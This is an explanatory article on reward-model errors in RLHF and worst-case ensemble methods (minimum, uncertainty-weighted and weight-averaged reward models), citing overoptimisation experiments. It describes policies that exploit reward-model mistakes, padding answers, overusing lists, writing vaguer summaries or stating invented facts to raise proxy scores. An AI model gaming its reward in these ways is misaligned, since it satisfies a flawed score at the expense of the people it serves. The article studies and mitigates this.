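# Worst-case optimisation of reward models and the stability of language model outputs

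## Reward models, their errors and what "unstable output" means

A language model turns a prompt into a probability distribution over possible responses. Before release, developers usually adjust that distribution so that people like the responses better, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which one they would pick, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns from limited data and makes mistakes. Worst-case optimisation is a family of methods that account for those mistakes by training the language model to do well under the least favourable score, or the least favourable reward function, that the evidence allows. Researchers often justify these methods by saying they will make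 output more stable, but "stable" can mean several quite different things.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The language model before the last step is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The language model being optimised is the policy, $\pi$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.

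Each item of preference data consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^w$ and a rejected response $y^l$. The reward model has to turn such comparisons into a number $\hat r(x,y)$ for every response. The usual bridge is a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^w) - \hat r(x,y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

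Equal scores mean an even chance that a person prefers either response. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^w) - \hat r(x,y^l)\big)\big],$$

which grows large when the reward model puts the rejected response well ahead. Only differences enter the formula. Adding five points to every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a single score means nothing until one sets it beside another.

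The last step maximises the average score minus a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The charge is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$; it equals zero when the two distributions agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. The objective has an exact solution,

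$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

so the ideal policy takes the reference probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential in the score.

Nobody can evaluate that formula over every possible text, so practitioners approximate it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, compares each score with the one a separate value network predicted, and makes the better-than-predicted responses more likely, in steps of limited size. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), replaces the value network's prediction with a baseline calculated from the scores of a group of responses to the same prompt. DeepSeek's version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) keeps the limit on step size and the KL penalty. Best-of-n sampling involves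 no training. It draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score.

### How a small error grows

The exponential in the solution can turn a small error in the reward model into a large change in the policy. For example, two responses might deserve the same score and be equally likely under the reference policy. If the reward model overrates one of them by half a point and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal policy gives that response $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as often as the other.

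Best-of-n has the same weakness, because picking the highest score also picks the luckiest error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. Let the score be true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. The expected quality of a response with score $\hat x$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

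If noise and quality vary equally, a response that scores four points above average is on average only two points better.

Under these assumptions, a higher score still means higher expected quality, so harder optimisation would keep improving quality, though by less than it raises the score. Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse on the kinds of answers that optimisation favours. Gao and his co-authors give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where extra length helps.

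### The gold-reward test

Measuring that fall requires a judge that the policy is not trained against. Human judges cost too much for so many measurements, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and used their scores as the proxy reward. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

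The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed with it for a while, peaked and then fell, a pattern that they named overoptimisation. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two short formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two formulas, and $b$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. In the best-of-n case, the gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$. The team chose this formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, so the gold reward declined more slowly. More preference data also helped, though with fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance.

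Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO did not change the gold reward at any given KL divergence. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much as early stopping would have. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. If it holds in general, the penalty limits how far a policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes but does not make those mistakes less exploitable, which bears directly on the case for worst-case methods.

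Those experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. They optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting sampled responses according to the exponential formula above, without training a policy. The highest gold reward they reached grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only about 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fits almost equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the square root.

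Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold reward as the measure of quality, and the formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning accurately described how this measure rose and then fell.

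The gold judge in all three studies is itself a model and may have errors of its own. School mathematics problems can be used to check the result without such a judge, since their answers are either right or wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applied best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using an openly available reward model. As $n$ grew, accuracy first rose above that of the reference policy and then declined. No such test can detect a gap between the labels that people give and what they actually want, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

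### Why a low average error is not enough

A reward model trained until its error is tiny can still be inaccurate during optimisation, because developers measure the error on one set of responses and optimisation then moves the policy towards others.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives one particular harmful response once in a million tries. The reward model correctly scores every other response 0, but it gives the harmful one +2 instead of −1. Averaged over the reference policy's responses, the error is three millionths of a point, too small for an ordinary validation test to detect. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential formula multiplies the weight of that response by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and the ideal policy now gives it 99.8% of the time. The regret, meaning the gap between this policy's true reward and that of the best policy, is almost a full point. At $\beta = 1$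 the same error would do almost no harm, but the correct scores would also change the policy much less.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarises a general version of this result, from a joint paper with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others. They call a distribution of training data safe if every reward model whose expected error on it is below some limit $\varepsilon$ leads to a policy with acceptably low regret. Any distribution that gives every possible response some probability is safe once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. But the permitted $\varepsilon$ shrinks with the probability of the rarest response, which is very low for language. If $\varepsilon$ is fixed in advance, a distribution is unsafe whenever the data hardly cover the responses of some bad policy. A KL penalty does not restore the guarantee if, for each prompt, the reference policy gives at least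 one bad response a low enough probability. Their example is a chatbot whose training data teach it to refuse dangerous requests but contain almost no harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model can overrate answers in that style with almost no increase in its training error.

Huang and colleagues put a number on the same problem for methods that, like best-of-n, choose among samples from a fixed model. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$ be the average squared error of the reward model over the reference policy's responses. Let $C$ measure how poorly the reference policy covers the responses of some better policy; if the better policy always gives one response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. For any method of choosing a response, there is then a case in which it falls short of the better policy by at least

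$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}.$$

With $C = 100$ and a typical error of 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.25.

Both results are about what can happen. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model exists within the error limit, and the theorem doesn't estimate how often real training produces one. Lukas expects deep learning to do better than the worst case here, as it does elsewhere. In practice, a good validation score on familiar responses is weak evidence that a reward model is accurate on the responses that optimisation will find.

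### Reward models that disagree with one another

Validation also does not show how much a reward model's score depends on chance. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for one correct answer about who created Superman differed widely.

Their Appendix B extends the comparison to four public test sets, covering chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. For each preferred response they computed the variance of the ten scores. According to the text, these variances lie between 3 and 14, with a mean above 4 and a median above 3 on every set; a figure caption gives a median above 3.81 and values as high as 10. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of two points, and under the Bradley–Terry model a response that scores two points higher than another is preferred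 88% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so the ten models could still agree on preferences if their scores differed only by a constant. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also compared the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. That gap also varied substantially from model to model, so the disagreement concerns the preferences themselves.

The "ten models" are ten output layers on one shared network, Google's Gemma-2B-IT. The researchers first trained this network on the preference data with a single output layer, then froze it. A mistake in the shared network affects all ten scores alike and never shows up as disagreement. But the ten layers trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread in their scores may be left over from their random starting weights. The experiment shows that equally trained scorers can disagree badly,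 though it is a poor guide to how much ten fully separate models would disagree.

A single reward model can also be inconsistent. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines this fault as a reversal in which the model prefers $y^w$ to $y^l$, but prefers the altered $y^l$ once both responses have been changed in a way that leaves the human preference intact. In one example, the model correctly ranks "August 2, 1776" above "July 4, 1776" as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. Appending a stock warning to the right answer and a line of praise to the wrong one reverses the ranking. Paraphrasing can also reverse a ranking. The researchers had GPT-4o repeatedly reword the most influential words until the preference flipped, which shows that such rewordings exist but not how often ordinary rephrasing has the same effect.

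### Four kinds of instability

The true quality of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $r^{*}(x,y)$, which experiments approximate with a gold reward, and $J(\pi)$ is its average over prompts and the policy's responses. "Instability" can refer to at least four different things.

- Unstable reward scores: $\hat r(x,y)$ changes with the random seed of the reward model's training, or with harmless rewording. This happens before anyone has trained a policy. An ensemble, which is several reward models or output layers scoring the same response, can reveal the part that comes from the seed.
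- Decline during training: within one run, $J(\pi_t)$ falls as the step count $t$ rises, while the proxy reward still climbs. This is overoptimisation, and only an evaluation at several points along the run will show it.
- Run-to-run variance: the same recipe, repeated, yields finished policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ whose average qualities $J(\pi_1), \dots, J(\pi_k)$ differ. Banerjee and colleagues designed their variance-aware training to reduce this spread.
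- Bad answers from one policy: the policy stays fixed, and some of its many responses to a prompt are poor. The usual measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average quality of, say, the worst 5% of responses.

Any of these can improve while another stays the same or gets worse. For example, a team might train one reward model, freeze it and use it in every run. If that reward model overrates long answers, all the runs may drift towards the same padded style. Run-to-run variance is then low, but quality declines in each run. Similarly, one policy might produce only responses of quality 0, while another produces responses of quality +1 in 95% of cases and −19 in the rest. Both average exactly 0, and could do so in every run, but the 5% CVaR is 0 for the first and −19 for the second.

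Variety of wording is distinct from variation in quality. The entropy of $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different texts, while the variance of $r^{*}(x,y)$ over those texts measures how much their quality differs. A model asked the same question twenty times may phrase a correct answer in twenty ways, with no variation in quality. When it is asked for a drug dose, twenty nearly identical sentences can include one with a misplaced decimal point. Training that makes a model repeat itself lowers the entropy, but it makes the output much worse if the model settles on the sentence with the wrong dose.

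## Scoring each answer by the lowest of several reward models

The simplest worst-case method is to train several reward models on the same preference data, changing only the random seed, then score each response with all of them and keep the lowest score. A response gets a high reward only if every model scores it highly, so the policy gains nothing from a mistake that only one model makes.

### Three ways to combine the scores

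Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared this rule, which they call worst-case optimisation (WCO), with two others. For reward models $\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_k$, the three combined scores are

$$R_{\text{mean}}(x,y) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \hat r_i(x,y), \qquad R_{\text{WCO}}(x,y) = \min_i \hat r_i(x,y),$$

$$R_{\text{UWO}}(x,y) = R_{\text{mean}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\big(\hat r_i(x,y) - R_{\text{mean}}(x,y)\big)^2.$$

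The last rule, uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO), subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance among the scores. The rest of the procedure stays the same. The reward models are frozen, and the combined score replaces $\hat r$ in PPO or best-of-n.

Suppose five reward models score two responses to one prompt:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum (WCO) | UWO, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
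| A | 2.0, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.0 | 0.66 |
| B | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.9 | 1.03 |

A ranks higher on the mean, and B ranks higher on the minimum and on UWO. The scores alone don't show which ranking is right. Choosing by the minimum avoids a bad answer if A contains an invented citation that only the fifth model detected, but it rejects the better answer if the fifth model scored A low because of a quirk.

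UWO's verdict depends on $\lambda$. Below about 0.23, A moves back into first place. The right value also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. And the variance penalises unusually high scores as well as low ones. With $\lambda = 0.5$, scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 combine to −6, which is lower than any of the five. WCO has no coefficient to tune and never goes below the lowest score. (The mean and the minimum are also the two extremes of a single entropic formula.)

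WCO takes the minimum separately for each response, so a different model can supply it each time. In the example, the fifth model supplies it for A and the third for B. This is more pessimistic than finding the one reward model that is least favourable to the policy as a whole:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\min_i \hat r_i(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \min_i\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r_i(x,y)\big].$$

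Scoring each response by the lowest of its rewards can give a policy a much lower average score than any single reward model would. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, and one model scores them 3 and 0 while another scores them 0 and 3. Each model gives the policy an average of 1.5, but the lowest score for each response is 0, so the average of the lowest scores is also 0.

### Why the scores need a common zero

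Taking the minimum requires comparing scores across reward models, but the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all of a model's scores for a prompt, so each model's scores can be offset by a different constant.

If training had left all the fifth model's scores for this prompt three points higher, it would still put B two points ahead of A, and its loss would be the same. But its scores for A and B would be 2.0 and 4.0. The lowest score would then be 1.8 for A and 0.9 for B, so WCO would choose A. UWO would also switch to A, by 1.95 to 0.94. The mean would rise by 0.6 for both responses, leaving the gap between them unchanged. A shift of ten points downwards would be even worse, because the fifth model would then give the lowest score for every response and the other four would have no influence.

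Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding a small term to the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r(x,y^w) + \hat r(x,y^l))^2\big], \qquad \eta = 0.01.$$

The term pulls the two scores in a training pair towards opposite values, such as +1 and −1, so that each model's zero lies roughly midway between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, adds the same term to the loss for its ensembles. The term acts only on training pairs, so the models' zeros could still diverge on prompts very different from those in training. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, already have a fixed zero.

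Coste and colleagues describe an ordinary cross-entropy loss without this term. If their reward models had different zero points, that would have hurt WCO and UWO but not averaging the scores.

### The test with a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-reward experiment of Gao and colleagues with public models. They say they were the first to study ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in language models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Disagreement rates of about 25% are common among human annotators, so the team also made a copy of the data with 25% of the labels flipped. They trained five reward models, each on all the data but with a different random seed, which changed the output layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. The main experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters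 and a policy with 1.4 billion.

They ran best-of-n up to $n = 12{,}500$. With flipped labels, the gold reward under the mean eventually declined, while under WCO and UWO it did not. All three rules still finished well above the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones. (The abstract gives the larger figure as 70%.)

These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero of a reward score is arbitrary, but the win rates in the appendix are easier to read. With flipped labels, the response chosen by the ensemble beat the one chosen by a single reward model 57.8% of the time using the mean, 58.3% using WCO and 58.2% using UWO, with standard deviations of about one point. So nearly all the gain came from having five reward models rather than from taking the lowest score.

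The choice of rule mattered more for PPO. WCO and UWO reduced overoptimisation without a KL penalty, and a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to stop it without notably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final gold reward much lower. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty by itself had little more effect than stopping training early. With an ensemble, a weak penalty seems to be enough to prevent overoptimisation. When Coste and colleagues extended PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with flipped labels, the ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its peak.

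The rules also differed in win rates after PPO. With reward models of 7 million parameters and flipped labels, the policy trained on the mean was no better than one trained on a single reward model (50.8%), while WCO reached 57.9% and UWO 59.0%. The standard deviations are between three and four points, so WCO and UWO can't be told apart. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the mean reached 56.2% and UWO 63.1%.

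During PPO with flipped labels, the variance between the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% under UWO with $\lambda = 0.1$. This is consistent with a policy trained on the mean exploiting whichever model happens to overrate a response. With an ensemble, the developer also doesn't have to guess which reward model is safe. In best-of-n, the model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation, but some with lower losses did.

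Sample answers from the final policies show that no rule for combining scores stopped them from stating false facts. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained with WCO named Seattle–Tacoma and put it 43 miles away, while the one trained with UWO put it 70 miles east of the city. The airport is roughly 15 miles south of Seattle. Reward models with 44 million parameters probably cannot check a distance, so all five can give an invented one a high score.

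### Errors that all the members share

WCO rests on the assumption that at least one reward model does not overrate a bad response. Write each model's score as the true quality plus a shared error $s$ and an individual error $e_i$:

$$\hat r_i = r^{*} + s + e_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \min_i \hat r_i = r^{*} + s + \min_i e_i.$$

Taking the minimum removes high errors made by individual models but not errors that all the models share. If each of five models overrates a certain kind of response with probability 0.3 and they err independently, all five do so with probability $0.3^5$, or about one in 400. If they always err together, the probability is still 0.3, so the four extra models don't help. Even with independent errors, all five models would overrate about 30 of 12,500 samples of that kind, and best-of-n selects for the highest combined scores.

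Coste and colleagues built all five of their reward models on one pretrained network. To study how much error real reward models share, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google varied the pretraining too. They trained T5, a text model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using a different seed each time to set the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each network five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the source. The labels for the first two tasks were human preferences rather than a gold model's scores.

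The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary validation data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The differences appeared when one model picked the best of 64 summaries and the others scored its choice. That model gave its choices an average score of 2.88, while models from the same pretraining run gave them 2.63 and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Scoring with models from the same pretraining run therefore reveals less than half as much overestimation as scoring with models from other runs.

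To test whether this affects the output, the team built some ensembles from five reward models that shared pretraining and others from five that were pretrained separately. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the best-of-n response beat one from the reference policy. The team compared the responses using a T5 reward model larger than any in the ensembles.

| Scoring rule (3-billion-parameter reward models) | Reddit summaries, $n=64$ | Helpful dialogue, $n=32$ |
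|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Shared pretraining, minimum | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Separate pretraining, minimum | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Separate pretraining helped whether the scores were combined by mean or minimum. The minimum did worse than the mean in every comparison, and on helpful dialogue the gap was large enough to cancel the benefit of separate pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum worse overall and published its results only for best-of-n, so their PPO tables cover the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation.

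Some of this disadvantage may be statistical. If five models have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 on every response, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 0.45, and the error of their minimum has one of 0.67. The minimum is also about 1.16 points too low on average, but this shift is the same for every response and does not affect the ranking. Under these conditions the minimum is a noisier score than the mean. It can help only when the models disagree more about bad responses than about good ones.

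That may also explain why Coste and colleagues saw more benefit from cautious scoring. Their reward models were small and often trained on data with flipped labels. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the minimum did slightly better than the mean on Reddit summaries, 72.7% to 72.1%, when they used their smallest reward models and pretrained each one separately.

PPO moved the policy further from its starting point than best-of-n and led to clearer failures. On helpful dialogue with the smallest reward models, halving the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the judge's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean of five that shared pretraining. The drop was smaller, from 1.75 to 1.22, with the mean of five that were pretrained separately. Scores from a second judge, a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not seen the preference data,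 showed more overoptimisation than the T5 judge's scores, which suggests that a judge trained on the same data as the reward models shares some of their errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for unwanted patterns that the ensemble had not prevented. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After PPO against the ensemble's mean, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter news summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to contradict the article.

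These tests used the mean, and the minimum might have done better in one of them. Only three of the five reward models raised the share of lists to about 50% when used alone, so the other two could have limited the increase. But all five made the Reddit summaries longer and the news summaries less specific, and no way of combining their scores can correct an error they all share. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between preferred and rejected, but that the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

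### Making cheap members less alike

Pretraining five networks costs far more than most teams can afford. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to get several reward models from one pretrained network. It leaves a pretrained $d \times d$ weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times d$, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$. The corrections often have less than 1% as many parameters as the original model, so an ensemble needs one copy of the network and a small set of corrections for each reward model.

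Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA members gave poor estimates of uncertainty, and they suspected that the members were too similar. Their remedy is to stack the $A$ matrices of all $N$ members into one tall matrix $\mathbf{A}$ and to favour a large value of

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{A}\|_{*}}{\|\mathbf{A}\|_F}$$

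during training. The numerator, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the members are identical, the stacked matrix has rank at most $r$ and the ratio cannot exceed $\sqrt{r}$. If their rows are all independent, it can reach $\sqrt{Nr}$.

The policy's reward is then the mean score minus a multiple of the members' standard deviation, measured relative to its running average. Zhai and colleagues combine this with a KL penalty because the KL penalty alone fails to penalise some poor responses. For a single sampled response, the KL penalty is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is negative whenever the policy is less likely than the reference policy to give that response. If a poor response of this kind is sampled in training and the reward model overrates it, the policy learns to produce it more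 often. Disagreement among the members would still lower the response's reward.

They tested the method on Reddit summaries with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and on helpful dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter one. They report that the uncertainty penalty was key to reducing overoptimisation. *UMM-RM* (2025), a later paper on merged reward models, cites a separate comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear output layers on one shared network.

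None of this replaces separate pretraining, because all the members still inherit the base network's errors. The extra term pushes their weights apart, but members with very different weights can still rank responses the same way.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, combine the reward models before any scoring takes place. They fine-tune $M$ reward models with parameters $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$ and average the parameters themselves:

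$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac1M \sum_{i=1}^M \phi_i.$$

Weight averaging produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than one reward model, whereas WCO has to run all of them on every response. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a network that doesn't work. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network, however, have weights close enough together that their averages are also good models. Weight averaging therefore depends on the shared pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues identified as a weakness. Within that limit, Ramé and colleagues vary the reward models by using different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates, and by starting them from different checkpoints of the same earlier fine-tuning run.

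In a simplified model of why parameter averaging helps, each training run picks up feature $j$ of the data with probability $p_j$. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a weight proportional to $p_j$. Averaging their parameters gives it a weight proportional to $p_j^2$, because the feature has to be present both in the part of the network that detects it and in the part that uses it. A feature that 90% of runs learn then outweighs one that 20% learn by about 20 to 1, instead of 4.5 to 1. Parameter averaging therefore reduces the influence of features that few runs learn, including those that come from memorising wrong labels. In an experiment with 25% of the training labels swapped, parameter averaging memorised fewer of the wrong labels than score averaging and was more accurate on summaries from new policies.

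But a feature that every run learns has $p_j = 1$ and keeps its full weight. If all the reward models give longer answers higher scores, WARM's averaged model does too, and so does the minimum of their scores.

In the experiments on Reddit summaries, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by an AI labeller of the same kind that had produced the preference data. Averaging more reward models delayed the fall in quality but did not prevent it, and peak quality was no higher with ten models than with six. To save computation, Ramé and colleagues compared WARM with the mean score of only two reward models, and they did not test the minimum. Averaging two models' weights worked better than averaging two models' scores, but whether WARM beats WCO is still unknown. A developer also cannot apply both to the same models, because merging the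 weights leaves no disagreement to measure.

The choice of starting network may matter more than any of these rules. *RewardUQ* compares the accuracy and calibration of several kinds of ensemble and other uncertainty estimates on preference pairs, and finds that model size and initialisation have the largest effect. It suggests that most earlier work, which started from general-purpose pretrained models, would probably have done better with networks already tuned for reward modelling. The comparison does not measure the quality of policies trained afterwards. It also draws on research papers, which are a poor guide to how often commercial developers use ensembles.

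## A single formula from the average to the worst case

The mean gives every reward model's score equal weight, while the minimum gives all the weight to the lowest. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula with one adjustable number. The mean and the minimum are the formula's two extremes, and UWO is a special case. The paper is purely theoretical, so it can clarify what each rule assumes but not which one leads to better answers.

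### Deriving the formula

Start with a probability distribution $p$ over the reward that a response might deserve. For an ensemble, $p$ puts equal probability on each of the $K$ scores. Now imagine an adversary who wants the response to look as bad as possible and may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$, at a price of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

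$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) \,\big\}.$$

This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which optimises for the worst probability distribution near the estimated one. Here a penalty on the distance, rather than a fixed limit, keeps $Q$ near $p$.

To solve for $Q$, add a multiplier $\nu$ for the requirement that its probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each $Q(r)$ to zero:

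$$r + \beta\big(\log Q(r) + 1\big) - \beta\log p(r) - \nu = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q^{*}(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{C}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The adversary's best choice is the original distribution with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially as the reward falls. Since $\log(Q^{*}/p) = -r/\beta - \log C$, the price of this change is

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q^{*}\,\|\,p) = -\mathbb{E}_{Q^{*}}[r] - \beta\log C.$$

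Adding the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{Q^{*}}[r]$ cancels the first term and leaves

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Finance texts call this the entropic risk measure.

Response A from the earlier example has scores of 2.0, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and −1.0. At $\beta = 1$, the adversary raises the probability of the lowest score from 20% to 83%, which lowers the expected reward from 1.36 to −0.49. The penalty for this change adds 0.91, so the effective reward is 0.42.

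### From the mean to the minimum

For large $\beta$, expand the formula in powers of $1/\beta$:

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $p$, and $\kappa_3$ measures its skew, which is negative when the long tail is on the low side. As $\beta$ grows, every term except the mean vanishes.

For small $\beta$, take the lowest score $r_{\min}$ out of the average:

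$$\tilde r = r_{\min} - \beta \log\Big(\frac1K \sum_{i=1}^K e^{-(r_i - r_{\min})/\beta}\Big).$$

The quantity in the large brackets lies between $1/K$ and 1, so the effective reward is at least the lowest score and exceeds it by at most $\beta \log K$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, so does this difference, and the formula becomes WCO.

If $p$ is a normal (Gaussian) distribution, $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ equals $\exp(-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2)$. The expansion then stops after two terms:

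$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is UWO with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. For any other distribution it is an approximation. The table compares the approximation with the exact formula for A and for response B, whose five scores all lie between 0.9 and 1.2.

| $\beta$ | Weight on A's lowest score | A, exact | A, Gaussian shortcut | B, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
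| 3 | 40% | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 52% | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.42 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | −0.84 | −5.65 | 1.00 |

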